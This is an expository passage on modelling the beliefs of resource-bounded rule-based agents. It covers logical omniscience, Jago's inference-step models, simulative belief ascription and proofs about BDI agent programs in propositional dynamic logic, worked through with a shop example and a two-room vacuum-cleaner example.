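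Some forward-chaining agents never halt, for instance because their rules contain arithmetic. From the fact that 0 is a ticket number and the rule "if x is a ticket number, so is x + 1", an agent can add beliefs for ever. The closed set of beliefs is infinite, but the agent has derived only a finite part of it at any moment, so closure is an idealisation even under the agent's own logic, however coarse the time steps. Alechina and Logan suggest using a timeout to match the inference to the model. If the designer samples the agent's state every ten minutes, its beliefs are whatever its algorithm produces in ten minutes. An agent that makes a thousand inferences a second would derive 600,000 ticket numbers in that time.

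The infinite supply of ticket numbers can also keep the agent from drawing easy conclusions. Suppose it also has the fact "there is smoke" and the rule "if there is smoke, there is a fire". It could infer in one step that there is a fire, but if the program always picks the ticket rule when both rules apply, it never will. The timeout gives the right result here only if the designer runs the agent's actual algorithm, including the order in which it picks its rules. Asking what the agent could derive in 600,000 steps would wrongly credit it with the belief that there is a fire.

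Alechina and Logan think it is safest to make no closure assumption about a resource-bounded agent and to model each inference as a separate transition between states.

### What the remedies ascribe

Logicians have proposed many other ways of avoiding omniscience. The table compares six definitions of belief by applying them to a forward-chaining agent that has just stored p ("the power is off") and p → q ("if the power is off, the screen is dark") but has not yet applied the rule. The agent does not believe q now, but it will after one more cycle. One of the definitions comes from *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000), which equips each agent with a "belief machine" that accepts sentences and answers questions.

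| Account | The agent believes φ if | Does it believe q now? |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque's explicit belief | φ is true in every situation that its beliefs leave open, where a situation may leave a sentence undecided or make it both true and false | No |
| Fagin and Halpern's awareness | φ is true at every accessible world, and φ is on a list of sentences the agent is aware of | Yes, if q is on the list |
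| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm, run on its data, answers "yes" to φ | Yes, if the algorithm applies rules |
| Konolige's deduction structures | Its own rules yield φ from its basic beliefs in any number of steps | Yes |
| Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine | The machine answers "yes" when asked φ | Yes, if the machine applies rules when asked |
| Lorini's explicit belief | φ is in its belief base | No |

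Hector Levesque's answer is right about this agent, but for a reason unrelated to time. He introduced the distinction between explicit belief, which is what an agent actively holds to be true, and implicit belief, which is whatever follows from that. If p → q means "not p or q", then a situation that makes p both true and false, and leaves q undecided, makes both of the agent's stored sentences true without making q true. So the agent does not explicitly believe q, and this will not change over time unless something adds q to its beliefs. But every situation that makes p true also makes "p or r" true, for any r. The agent therefore explicitly believes that the power is off or pigs can fly, a sentence its program would never produce. Kaplan and Schubert observe that agents modelled in Levesque's logic and several like it are still perfect reasoners, only in a weaker logic. They also object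 that many logics of explicit belief can no longer predict easy inferences. For example, someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept the possible-worlds definition but added awareness as a condition. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if it knows it in the usual omniscient sense and is also aware of it. This excludes the flying pigs, but it fails on Konolige's two chess programs. When S1 asks S2 whether White has a forced win, S2 becomes aware of the sentence "White has a forced win" and, we can suppose, of its negation. One of the two follows from the rules of chess, so S2 explicitly knows the answer as soon as it understands the question. A designer could keep both sentences off the list of sentences S2 is aware of until S2 has worked out the answer. But then the list would record what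 S2 has worked out, and the possible worlds would add nothing. Jago, in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, reads the awareness approach as an unwitting concession that an account of belief without omniscience has to refer to sentences.

Konolige's deduction structures satisfy the condition about internal logic, because the designer gives each agent its own rules. They do not satisfy the condition about time, because an agent believes everything that its rules would eventually yield. A chess program may have all the rules it needs to search the whole game, one move at a time, and lack only the time. But an agent modelled by a deduction structure with those rules believes the right answer about White's prospects. To make S2 ignorant, the designer has to remove rules that S2 has. Jago complains that deduction structures avoid omniscience only by reducing the agent's logical ability.

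Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge, which has the same problem. Each state of the agent includes data and an algorithm for answering questions, and the agent knows whatever the algorithm affirms. As Alechina and Logan note, the algorithm takes no time in this model, and running it is not one of the system's transitions. An exhaustive search of chess would eventually stop with an answer, so in this model S2 already knows the answer. Adding a timeout would fix this.

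Kaplan and Schubert aim for the ordinary sense of "believes", in which people believe what they can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether twelve is a prime number would claim to have known it all along. Those who can say whether 97 is prime, or whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins are equally long, usually say that they worked it out. A belief machine covers only the effortless part. Two functions describe it:

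- ASK(S, φ) is "yes" or "no", according to whether a machine in state S believes φ.
- TELL(S, φ) is the state the machine enters when it receives the sentence φ in state S. It may or may not believe φ in the new state.

Slower reasoning takes place outside the belief machine, and the agent then TELLs the machine the result. On this account, S2 does not believe that White has a forced win, because the search for an answer is not part of its belief machine. But the formal definition doesn't rule out including such a search. It requires only that ASK always answer in finite time, which an exhaustive search of chess would do, so the designer has to decide what counts as effortless.

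TELL represents how an agent's beliefs change as it learns, and algorithmic knowledge has no counterpart to it. In a deduction structure, an agent can learn only by adding a basic belief, even one that contradicts the others. A belief machine can reject the new sentence or drop an old one. It can also answer "yes" to "I do not believe φ" after querying itself about φ and getting "no". No deduction rule can produce this answer, because rules work from beliefs the agent has, and this answer depends on the absence of one.

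Emiliano Lorini's logic starts from the belief base. An agent explicitly believes the sentences in its base, and implicitly believes whatever is true in every state of the system where all those sentences are true. The base thus determines which states are accessible, supplying the accessibility relation that nobody could find in a BDI agent's code. But an agent with a contradictory base still implicitly believes everything. The agent with the dark screen believes q implicitly but not explicitly, and neither operator can express that it is one cycle away from believing q explicitly.

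Others have looked for a common framework. Wooldridge, in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, shows how to derive a single structure, the belief extension relation, for any belief system with a few basic properties. *An algorithmic impossible-worlds model of belief and knowledge* combines algorithmic knowledge with impossible worlds, and ties what an agent believes to how it is disposed to act. Alechina and Logan (2001), in *Logical Omniscience and the Cost of Deliberation*, propose two logics that take account of deliberation time and keep more or less standard possible worlds. The success of a delay logic depends on the length of the delay. If every consequence has the same fixed delay, the agent is omniscient as soon as the delay is over, so S2 still knows about White's forced win, but a little later than before.

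### After some course of thought

Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, thinks that weakening the agent's logic is the wrong strategy altogether. Even a very weak closure principle will be false of some agents at some moments. A logic without any such principle tells us almost nothing about an agent, which then looks "logically ignorant". Duc's way out is to connect an agent's present knowledge with what it will know if it thinks. His axiom for modus ponens is

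KA ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨F⟩KB

where K stands for knowledge (he says that the main arguments apply to belief as well) and ⟨F⟩ means "after some course of thought". If the agent knows A and knows that A implies B, it can come to know B. It need not know B yet. In Duc's system one cannot even prove that an agent that knows "A and B" knows A.

The axioms also require the agent to remember what it knows while it thinks. Duc restricts this requirement to sentences that do not deny knowledge, because "I do not know B" can be true when the agent starts thinking and become false once it works out B. He rejects negative introspection for the same reason, since an agent that sets out to discover that it doesn't know B may know B by the time it has finished.

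Duc proves that ⟨F⟩KA is a theorem for every tautology A of propositional logic, so his agents can come to know any tautology. Jago objects that some tautologies are too long for any agent to hold in its memory, so no agent can ever come to know them. ⟨F⟩ covers courses of thought of any length, so S2 can come to know whether White has a forced win. This is true of an ideal S2 with unlimited time, but it doesn't help S1 decide whether to start playing.

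### The iBook discount

Jago counts the inference steps of a rule-based agent that fires one rule per cycle. As in his fan models, each inference leads to a state with one new belief, and ◇φ means that φ holds after at least one of the possible next steps. He also uses □φ, which means that φ holds after all of them.

His example is a shop program with two rules. A customer who has spent more than 1000 is a premium customer, and a premium customer gets 10% off any product. The agent begins with three facts: Jones has spent more than 1000, the iBook is a product, and the sunglasses are a product. It then reasons as follows.

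| State | Cycles so far | Belief just added | What the agent can infer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | None | Jones is a premium customer |
| s₁ | 1 | Jones is a premium customer | The iBook discount or the sunglasses discount |
| s₂ | 2 | Jones gets 10% off the iBook | The sunglasses discount |
| s₂′ | 2 | Jones gets 10% off the sunglasses | The iBook discount |
| s₃ | 3 | Whichever discount was missing | Nothing new |

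In s₀ only the rule about premium customers applies, so s₁ is the only possible next state. The discount rule then applies to both products, and the program does not determine which comes first, so the next state can be either s₂ or s₂′. Both lead to s₃, where the agent has derived both discounts and holds six facts in all. No rule can add anything there, so the agent stays in s₃ and holds the same six facts after every later cycle.

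Let d be "Jones gets 10% off the iBook". Three statements about s₀ describe when the agent believes it:

- ◇◇Bd is true, because the agent can believe d after two cycles, by way of s₂.
- □□Bd is false, because after two cycles it may be in s₂′ instead.
- □□□Bd is true, because after three cycles it believes d whichever way it went.

Under a closure assumption, the agent would believe at s₀ that both discounts apply. The assumption is harmless if a cycle takes a millisecond and the shop prints the bill a minute later. But if the till reads the agent's memory after exactly two cycles, Jones may pay the full price for his iBook.

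Jago's models also differ from some earlier ones in separating what the agent can believe from what it must believe. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis's step logic numbers each cycle of reasoning and so keeps track of time. But each step fully determines the next, so, as Jago points out, the logic cannot distinguish what an agent can derive in two steps from what it must. Konolige's model and Duc's ⟨F⟩ do not count steps.

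If the order of its rules is left open, the agent with the ticket numbers and the smoke can, after one cycle, believe that there is a fire. But there is no number of cycles after which it must believe this, since it may spend all of them on ticket numbers.

### Representing belief and modelling it

Like Alechina and Logan, Jago defines belief by a list of sentences attached to each state. He quotes the complaint that such accounts give us only "ways of representing knowledge" and do not model it, so studying them gives little insight into knowledge. A possible-worlds model explains why an agent that believes "p and q" also believes p, whereas a list either includes both sentences or does not.

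Jago's reply is to prove things about the lists. His main example is a theorem he calls belief convergence. Suppose an agent starts in state r and could be in either s or u after n cycles. Then it can go on from s, and it can go on from u, in such a way that it ends up with exactly the same beliefs. The proof uses the fact that these agents only ever add beliefs:

1. Let X be the beliefs that the agent added on the way from r to s, and Y those it added on the way to u.
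2. In u, the agent still has all the beliefs it had in r. It can therefore fire the rules that took it from r to s, in the same order, skipping any whose conclusion it already has. Each rule's conditions are available when its turn comes.
3. The agent then believes everything it believed in r, together with X and Y.
4. By the same reasoning, it can fire the rules that led to u after it has reached s, and arrive at the same set.

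In the shop, s₂ and s₂′ both lead to s₃. The theorem also implies that if the agent halts, it ends with the same beliefs whatever order it fired its rules in, since two different final states could never converge. A designer who waits for a forward-chaining agent to finish can therefore speak of the closure of its beliefs without knowing how it chose among its rules. If the agent doesn't halt, convergence guarantees much less. The agent with the ticket numbers can always still reach the belief that there is a fire, but it may never do so.

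Jago also proves that two states with the same sentences agree on every formula of his language, including those about the future. Such an agent's current beliefs therefore determine everything that it can believe and everything that it must believe after any number of cycles. This result and belief convergence come from the way the program leads from one list to the next, not from the definition of B itself. The complaint is fair about a list at a single moment, which could contain any sentences, but not about the sequence of lists, which the program greatly restricts.

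The restriction to agents that never give up a belief is necessary. Suppose a shop's program has one rule that reserves an item if it is in stock, and another that deletes the belief "the item is in stock" when a stock check is due. The program will come to believe that it has reserved the item if the reservation comes first, but not if the deletion does. Jago mentions rules that delete beliefs as future work.

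### Agents that ascribe beliefs to one another

Like their designer, robots that work together may need to predict what another robot will conclude before they decide what to do. If two robots run the same program, one can use its own copy to predict what the other will believe, which Kaplan and Schubert call simulative reasoning. The robot takes the sentences that it knows the other believes, TELLs them to a fresh copy of its own belief machine, and ASKs the copy about a further sentence. If the answer is "yes", it concludes that the other robot believes that sentence too.

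Kaplan and Schubert prove that these conclusions are always right if the belief machines of all agents work in the same way and meet three constraints:

- TELLing a machine something that it already believes does not change what it believes.
- Whatever a machine believes at some point, it could have come to believe by starting afresh and learning a finite series of sentences, without giving up any belief along the way.
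- The order in which it learns such a series makes no difference to what it believes at the end.

Limited reasoning can violate the constraint about sentences that the machine already believes. Suppose a robot's machine applies at most one rule when it answers a question. The robot has learned that the power is off, that the screen is dark if the power is off, and that nobody can read the warning if the screen is dark. When asked whether the screen is dark, it answers "yes" after one inference. When asked whether anybody can read the warning, it doesn't conclude that nobody can, because that takes two inferences. A colleague with an identical machine knows only that the robot believes both that the screen is dark and that nobody can read the warning if the screen is dark. The colleague TELLs its machine those two sentences, and the machine infers in one step that nobody can read the warning.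 The colleague then wrongly ascribes this belief to the robot, because the simulation started from a conclusion that the robot needs its one inference to reach.

Kaplan and Schubert give a case in which introspection leads one agent to misjudge what another believes. Suppose a machine answers "yes" to whatever it has learned, and also to "I do not believe φ" whenever it finds that it doesn't believe φ. A robot has learned that the door is open and that the lift is working. Its colleague knows only about the first belief, so it simulates the robot with a machine that has learned only that the door is open. That machine answers "yes" to "I do not believe that the lift is working", and the colleague wrongly concludes that the robot believes this about itself. Few agents know everything that another has learned, so it is unsafe to ascribe a conclusion by simulation if further information could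 overturn it.

In *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) formally model a system of agents with bounded computation and memory that reason about each other's beliefs. They find that the agents sometimes ascribe beliefs to each other incorrectly, and suggest adding the agents' reasoning strategies to the logic. Running such agents for longer may not remove these errors, because their ascriptions aren't guaranteed to be correct even in the limit.

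The shop example shows why. Suppose the discount agent has room for only five facts and stops when its memory is full. A separate billing agent knows the discount agent's facts, rules and memory size, and wants to know which discounts it believes in. If the discount agent had room for six facts, the billing agent could wait three cycles and ascribe both beliefs to it. But with room for only five, the discount agent stops after two cycles, in either s₂ or s₂′. Belief convergence no longer holds, because the proof assumed there is always room for one more belief. Both outcomes are consistent with everything the billing agent knows, so if it guesses that the discount agent believes in the iBook discount, it may be permanently wrong.

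The billing agent can solve this problem if it knows the discount agent's reasoning strategy, which is its order of preference among the sentences it could derive. If it knows that the discount agent deals with products in alphabetical order, it can work out that the iBook discount fills the discount agent's memory. A bounded agent that knows another's strategy will ascribe beliefs to it correctly in the limit, though perhaps not at the start. It is reasonable to expect two copies of one program to know each other's strategy, but an agent will often know neither the strategy nor the rules of a stranger's program.

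Ascribing beliefs also takes the ascriber time and memory. *Factive mindreading* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies 2026), a study in cognitive science, examines how a mindreader with limited resources can best use them. In its analysis, it is often optimal to track which facts another agent also knows, without representing the content of that agent's beliefs. Simulated agents that used this strategy tended to make mistakes in the same cases as non-human primates and young children, and more sophisticated ones still avoided representing beliefs unless they had to. A billing agent using this strategy would note that the discount agent also knows how much Jones has spent. The note takes little time or memory, and it is enough while their records agree. If the discount agent is working from last month's figure, the billing agent has to represent a belief that it does not share.

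## Proving what an agent program does in terms of its beliefs

A designer who has decided which beliefs to ascribe to a program in each state can try to prove how those beliefs change as the program runs. The easiest programs to start with are those that store beliefs without drawing conclusions from them, because the designer then doesn't have to decide anything about closure. Existing logics for proving things about programs also apply to agent programs, but they have no belief operator, so a designer needs a reason to add one.

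### A law for every p

An ordinary program logic describes each state with propositional variables, each of which is true or false. For a robot vacuum cleaner that looks after two rooms, a designer might choose these four:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u1 | The agent believes that room 1 is clean |
| u2 | The agent has the goal that room 1 is clean |
| u3 | The agent believes that room 2 is clean |
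| u4 | The agent has the goal that room 2 is clean |

Suppose the designer wants to require that the agent never pursues a goal it believes it has achieved. They can write ¬(u1 ∧ u2) for room 1 and ¬(u3 ∧ u4) for room 2. Both formulas are right, but in the logic u1 is no more closely related to u2 than to u4, and the pairing appears only in the designer's glossary. If the robot has to handle a third room, somebody must remember to add ¬(u5 ∧ u6), and nobody could tell from the formulas alone that it was missing.

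The designer of an agent programming language has a worse problem, because the requirement should hold for every program written in the language, and the variables for most of those programs do not exist yet.

With the belief and goal operators that Alechina and Logan recommend, the requirement is the single law mentioned earlier:

Bp → ¬Gp, for every p

The companion law for −p, the goal of making p false, is G−p → Bp. For example, an agent aims to leave room 1 only if it believes it is in room 1. In the languages that Alechina and Logan have in mind, both laws hold because, whenever an action changes the agent's beliefs, the interpreter deletes any goals the agent now believes it has achieved.

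### The vacuum cleaner

Alechina, Dastani and colleagues prove theorems about such a vacuum cleaner in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*. They wrote its program in SimpleAPL, a simplified version of the BDI languages 3APL and 2APL that retains beliefs, goals, actions, plans and rules for choosing plans.

A SimpleAPL agent's belief base is a set of simple sentences without negation, and Bp is true when p is in the base. If p is not in the base, the agent counts as believing that p is false. This is called the closed-world assumption. For example, an agent with no information about room 1 counts as believing that room 1 is dirty. Unlike the robot with two temperature sensors, this agent cannot hold contradictory beliefs or suspend judgement.

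The designer specifies each action by what the agent must believe beforehand and how its beliefs change afterwards. The vacuum cleaner has five such specifications, two of them for the same action in different rooms:

| Action | The agent must believe | Change in its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | It is in room 1 | It is in room 2, and no longer in room 1 |
| Move left | It is in room 2 | It is in room 1, and no longer in room 2 |
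| Suck | It is in room 1 and its battery is charged | Room 1 is clean and the battery is flat |
| Suck | It is in room 2 and its battery is charged | Room 2 is clean and the battery is flat |
| Charge | Its battery is flat | Its battery is charged |

Alechina and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always succeed.

Three planning rules determine what the agent may do:

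| Rule | Goal | Belief | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room 1 | Room 1 is clean | The battery is charged | If in room 1, suck; otherwise move left, then suck |
| Clean room 2 | Room 2 is clean | The battery is charged | If in room 2, suck; otherwise move right, then suck |
| Recharge | None | The battery is flat | If in room 2, charge; otherwise move right, then charge |

In each round, the agent picks any rule whose goal and belief conditions hold and carries out that rule's plan from start to finish. The recharging rule has no goal condition, so the agent can use it whenever the battery is flat.

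### The program in dynamic logic

Propositional dynamic logic, or PDL, is a logic for reasoning about what programs do. It has two operators for each program ρ, a diamond and a box:

- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true in a state if at least one complete execution of ρ from that state ends with φ true.
- [ρ]φ is true in a state if every complete execution of ρ from that state ends with φ true.

For example, ⟨suck⟩Bc₁ means that the agent can perform the action suck and end up believing that room 1 is clean (c₁). If ρ has no complete execution from a given state, then in that state ⟨ρ⟩φ is false and [ρ]φ is true for every φ.

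PDL builds complex programs from single actions in four ways:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ₁; ρ₂ | Run ρ₁, then ρ₂ |
| ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ | Run either ρ₁ or ρ₂ |
| φ? | Continue if φ is true; otherwise there is no execution |
| ρ* | Run ρ any finite number of times, possibly none |

The instruction "if φ then π₁ else π₂" becomes (φ?; π₁) ∪ (¬φ?; π₂). The symbol ∪ denotes a choice between two programs, and here the state determines which one runs, because only one of the two tests can succeed.

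Let r₁ and r₂ stand for being in room 1 and room 2, c₁ and c₂ for those rooms being clean, and b for a charged battery. One round of the vacuum cleaner's program is then the PDL program vac, which has one line for each rule:

- ((Gc₁ ∧ Bb)?; ((Br₁?; suck) ∪ (¬Br₁?; left; suck)))
- ∪ ((Gc₂ ∧ Bb)?; ((Br₂?; suck) ∪ (¬Br₂?; right; suck)))
- ∪ (¬Bb?; ((Br₂?; charge) ∪ (¬Br₂?; right; charge)))

### Three rounds are enough

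Alechina and colleagues state two theorems about an agent that starts in room 1 with a charged battery and wants both rooms clean. Here vac³ means three rounds in a row.

- Diamond theorem: Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Bb ∧ Br₁ → ⟨vac³⟩(Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)
- Box theorem: Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Bb ∧ Br₁ → [vac³](Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)

According to the diamond theorem, the agent can come to believe within three rounds that both rooms are clean. According to the box theorem, it will believe this after any three complete rounds. Alechina and colleagues knew of no model checker for PDL, so they used automatic theorem provers. One of these, MSPASS, proved the diamond theorem almost instantly.

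The theorems are also easy to check by hand. In the first round the battery is charged and the agent has both goals, so it can start with either room:

| Round | Room 1 first | State afterwards | Room 2 first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suck | In room 1, room 1 clean, battery flat | Move right, suck | In room 2, room 2 clean, battery flat |
| 2 | Move right, charge | In room 2, room 1 clean, battery charged | Charge | In room 2, room 2 clean, battery charged |
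| 3 | Suck | In room 2, both rooms clean, battery flat | Move left, suck | In room 1, both rooms clean, battery flat |

The agent has no choices after the first round. In the second, its battery is flat, so it can only recharge. In the third, its battery is charged and it has one goal left. Two rounds would not be enough, because cleaning a room uses up the whole charge. An agent that started with a flat battery would need four rounds.

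To prove the theorems, the prover needs axioms that describe the actions. The main axiom schema states that if an action's precondition holds, its postcondition holds afterwards, and anything the postcondition does not mention stays the same. If the agent cleans room 1 first, the schema yields these four formulas:

1. Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₁ ∧ Bb → [suck](Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₁ ∧ ¬Bb)
2. Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₁ ∧ ¬Bb → [right](Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₂ ∧ ¬Bb)
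3. Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₂ ∧ ¬Bb → [charge](Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₂ ∧ Bb)
4. Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₂ ∧ Bb → [suck](Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂ ∧ Br₂ ∧ ¬Bb)

These formulas describe only what happens if the agent acts. Another axiom schema states that the agent can perform an action whenever the action's precondition holds. Together they are enough to prove the diamond theorem, which requires only one successful execution.

Proving the box theorem also requires similar formulas for the other order, and the assumption that the agent always believes it is in exactly one room. The proof must rule out every unsuccessful execution, which requires the law Bp → ¬Gp. If an agent that had cleaned room 1 and recharged in room 2 still had the goal of cleaning room 1, it could go back in the third round and clean room 1 again, leaving room 2 dirty. Formula 1 does not rule out that goal, because its conclusion does not mention Gc₁, but the law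 does, because the agent believes that room 1 is clean. A designer who used u1 to u4 and forgot to add ¬(u1 ∧ u2) could still prove the diamond theorem but not the box theorem.

### Runs that get stuck

Alechina and colleagues say the box theorem shows that the agent is guaranteed to achieve its goal. A box formula cannot show this by itself, because it is true of any program that has no complete execution. For example, the vacuum cleaner can recharge in a fourth round, but then it has a charged battery and no goals, so no rule applies and it can never complete a fifth. So both [vac⁵](Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂) and [vac⁵]¬Bc₁ are true.

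The diamond theorem shows that the agent can complete three rounds, but even the two theorems together do not guarantee that it will. Suppose the robot's steering breaks and it can no longer move left. It can still clean room 1 first and then room 2, so the diamond theorem is true. If it cleans room 2 first, it recharges and then gets stuck there for ever trying to move left, and room 1 stays dirty. This run never completes a third round, so the box theorem is still true.

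The table of rounds shows that the original robot does not get stuck in either order. A designer can detect the broken steering by trying to prove, from the same starting point, that after any two complete rounds the agent can complete another. This property is written [vac²]⟨vac⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true.

Alechina and colleagues also proved that the agent is committed to cleaning room 1:

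Gc₁ → [vac⁺](Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁)

Here vac⁺ means one or more rounds. The formula means that after any number of rounds, an agent that starts with the goal of cleaning room 1 will either still have the goal or believe it has achieved it. They first proved that a single round preserves Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁, and the result for any number of rounds follows.

The proof depends on the fact that no action removes the belief that room 1 is clean. The same formula can fail for the battery. An agent that wants a charged battery will charge it and drop the goal, and may then use up the charge on cleaning. It is left with neither the belief that its battery is charged nor the goal of charging it. For single actions, however, there is a law that holds for every p and every action α:

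Gp → [α](Bp ∨ Gp)

It holds because an action removes a goal only if the agent then believes it has achieved that goal.

### Is B just a variable?

A sceptic could object that these proofs do not need a belief operator. The truth of Bp depends only on whether p is in the belief base, so Bp behaves like a new propositional variable. A designer could replace each Bp and Gp with a distinct variable and prove the same theorems in ordinary PDL.

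The objection is correct about any particular program, and the proofs support it. The input that Alechina and colleagues gave to MSPASS uses plain symbols such as bc1 and gc1, with comments explaining them to human readers. In one proof, the law Bp → ¬Gp appears as two separate formulas, one for each room, just as it would with u1 to u4. Alechina (2012), in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, accepts that agent programs "can be verified just as ordinary programs", but adds that it may be possible to exploit their additional properties.

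Most importantly, the operators let a designer state laws for all p. A designer could also do this with ordinary variables by naming them systematically, with bₚ for the belief that p and gₚ for the goal that p, and writing bₚ → ¬gₚ for every p. But b and g would then function as belief and goal operators.

Requirements are also easier to read. Someone who has learned the notation can judge whether Gc₁ → [vac⁺](Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁) expresses the commitment they wanted. To judge u2 → [vac⁺](u1 ∨ u2), they would have to consult the glossary and trust that it was right.

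Alechina and colleagues prove, once for the whole language, that a SimpleAPL agent's test of its beliefs succeeds exactly when the translation of that test is true in the corresponding state of the logic's model. With ordinary variables instead of the operators, a designer would need a separate argument that each variable, such as u1 or u2, corresponds to the right item in memory.

This result about the language does not protect against mistakes in what people type into a prover. For example, in the input for the commitment proof, the agent can charge only in room 2, although the list of actions allows it to charge anywhere. The discrepancy is harmless here because the planning rules never have the agent charge in room 1.

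Generating the input automatically would prevent such slips, but it would produce many formulas. Beliefs about location, battery and the two rooms give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the two possible goals raise this to 64. A simple generator would need 64 formulas per action to describe what the action leaves unchanged. Alechina and colleagues admit that this more or less turns theorem proving into model checking, because the formulas amount to a table of all the transitions. The law Bp → ¬Gp rules out 28 of the 64 combinations, but the number still grows exponentially as the designer adds beliefs and goals.

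The operators also add very little logic of belief. B applies only to simple sentences, so a designer cannot write BBp. If the program tests whether the agent believes "room 1 or room 2", the test translates to Br₁ ∨ Br₂, so the agent cannot believe that it is in one of the rooms without believing which. Alechina complains that existing tools treat beliefs and goals like any other data, even though they have logical structure, such as closure under the agent's own reasoning rules. But a SimpleAPL agent has no reasoning rules, so the vacuum cleaner can illustrate only the connection between beliefs and goals. B would be more useful in a logic for a forward-chaining agent, where a designer could also state laws about which beliefs lead to which others and how soon.

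### The same program under different strategies

What an agent does depends on its deliberation strategy as well as its program. The strategy determines which goals the agent attends to and how it carries out its plans. The vacuum cleaner finishes each plan before adopting another, and the formula vac has this strategy built in. In *A Logic of Agent Programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2007) handled two strategies by translating the program differently for each.

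*Reasoning about agent deliberation* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010) instead keeps one translation and describes each strategy with its own axioms. Its example is an agent that is at home, believes that it is raining, and wants to have breakfast and be at work. The agent's plan for getting to work is to check whether it is raining, take an umbrella if it is and sunglasses if not, and then walk. Its plan for breakfast is to eat. It must be at home to adopt either plan or to eat.

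| Strategy | What the agent does | How it can miss breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interleaved | Finishes one plan before adopting another | It adopts the work plan first and walks to work |
| Fully interleaved | At each step, adopts a plan or takes the next step of any current plan | The same way |
| Alternating, single action | Adopts a plan, then takes one step of one plan; repeats | It adopts both plans but takes only steps of the work plan, and is at work before it tries to eat |
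| Alternating, multi-action | Adopts a plan, then takes one step of every current plan; repeats | It cannot |

Under the multi-action strategy, an agent eats at once if it adopts the breakfast plan first. If it adopts the work plan first, it checks for rain, adopts the breakfast plan, and then takes its umbrella and eats, in either order, before walking to work. In that case, it is sure to eat before leaving only because the work plan is long enough. Without the rain check, it would take its umbrella in the first cycle and have to both walk and eat in the second, and if it walked first it would miss breakfast. Alechina and colleagues do not claim that any strategy is best for every task.

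To describe the strategies, they give each plan i three markers: startᵢ (the agent has adopted the plan), stepᵢ (it has just taken a step of it) and failᵢ (it could not perform the next action). Under the fully interleaved strategy, the agent can adopt plan i if the rule's goal and belief conditions hold and

¬startᵢ

Under the non-interleaved strategy, the last condition is instead that no plan is under way:

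¬start₁ ∧ ¬start₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬startₙ

To check the same property under another strategy, a designer replaces these axioms and leaves the translation of the program alone.

The failure marker also handles the case of the broken steering. In this version, an agent that cannot perform an action drops the plan and carries on. If the vacuum cleaner cannot move left, its attempt to clean room 1 counts as a complete run that leaves the room dirty, and that run is a counterexample to the box theorem.

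However, the formula Alechina and colleagues give for the breakfast guarantee is too strong as printed. It requires the agent to believe it has achieved both goals at the end of every run the translation describes. In one of these runs, the agent eats breakfast and stops before adopting its plan for work. The guarantee should cover only runs after which no rule applies.

### Matching the models to the program

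A proof in the logic applies to the program only if the logic's models match what the program does. But the models contain transitions that the program would never make. The vacuum cleaner's model, for instance, includes a transition for charging in room 1, although no plan includes charging there. Alechina and colleagues therefore consider only paths that the translation of the program describes. For each of the four strategies, they prove that the program can reach a given configuration from its starting point if and only if such a path leads to a state with the same beliefs and goals.

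A designer needs both directions of this result. If the program can reach a configuration, the model has a path to it, so no complete run of the program can be a counterexample to a proved box formula. Every path that the translation describes also corresponds to a run, so when a designer proves a diamond formula, the program can do what the formula describes.

The formulas concern only the ends of runs, when the agent has no plan in progress. Suppose a designer wants to show that the vacuum cleaner is never in room 2 with a flat battery while that room is dirty. From the usual starting point, this formula is true:

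[vac⁺](Br₂ ∧ ¬Bb → Bc₂)

After every complete round, if the agent believes that it is in room 2 with a flat battery, it also believes that room 2 is clean. But if it cleans room 1 first, this condition fails during the second round, after the agent moves right and before it charges. Alechina lists properties that must hold throughout a path as one of the complications of this approach, and mentions a separate logic for them.

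The method can also be slow. A procedure can always determine whether a property follows from the axioms, but in the worst case it takes time triple exponential in the size of the program. The translation grows only in proportion to the program, but the axioms that describe what stays the same can be exponentially larger, and reasoning about interleaved plans adds two more exponentials.

Alechina has also extended the logic to agents that revise their plans. In her example, a vacuum cleaner's attempt to move right sometimes fails. If it then cannot charge because it is still in room 1, it can replace the rest of its plan with a slower but reliable way of moving right, followed by charging. The extended logic adds an operator for having a plan, so a designer can distinguish what the agent has adopted a plan to do from what it could do. Like B, the operator describes only what the agent has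 stored, but it lets the designer state laws about every plan, such as that the agent never has two plans at once.

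## Verified beliefs and the facts they are about

The theorems about the vacuum cleaner prove that it will come to believe that both rooms are clean. The rooms will be clean only if its beliefs are correct, which Alechina and colleagues assumed for simplicity. A designer cannot assume this about a robot that searches a collapsed building, where dust can cover a camera and rubble can hide a person. A model checker can explore what such a robot does for every possible sensor reading, but the result is a guarantee only about the robot's beliefs and choices. To conclude anything about the person under the rubble, the designer has to add assumptions about the robot's sensors, motors and surroundings.

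### How a model checker reads B

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) introduced AgentSpeak(F), a variation of the BDI language AgentSpeak meant for verification. They showed how to translate its programs into Promela, the input language of a general-purpose model checker called Spin. Spin has no operators for belief or intention, so each needs a definition in terms of the program's data:

- The agent believes p if p is in its belief base.
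- The agent intends p if p is a goal that appears in one of the plans it is carrying out or has suspended.

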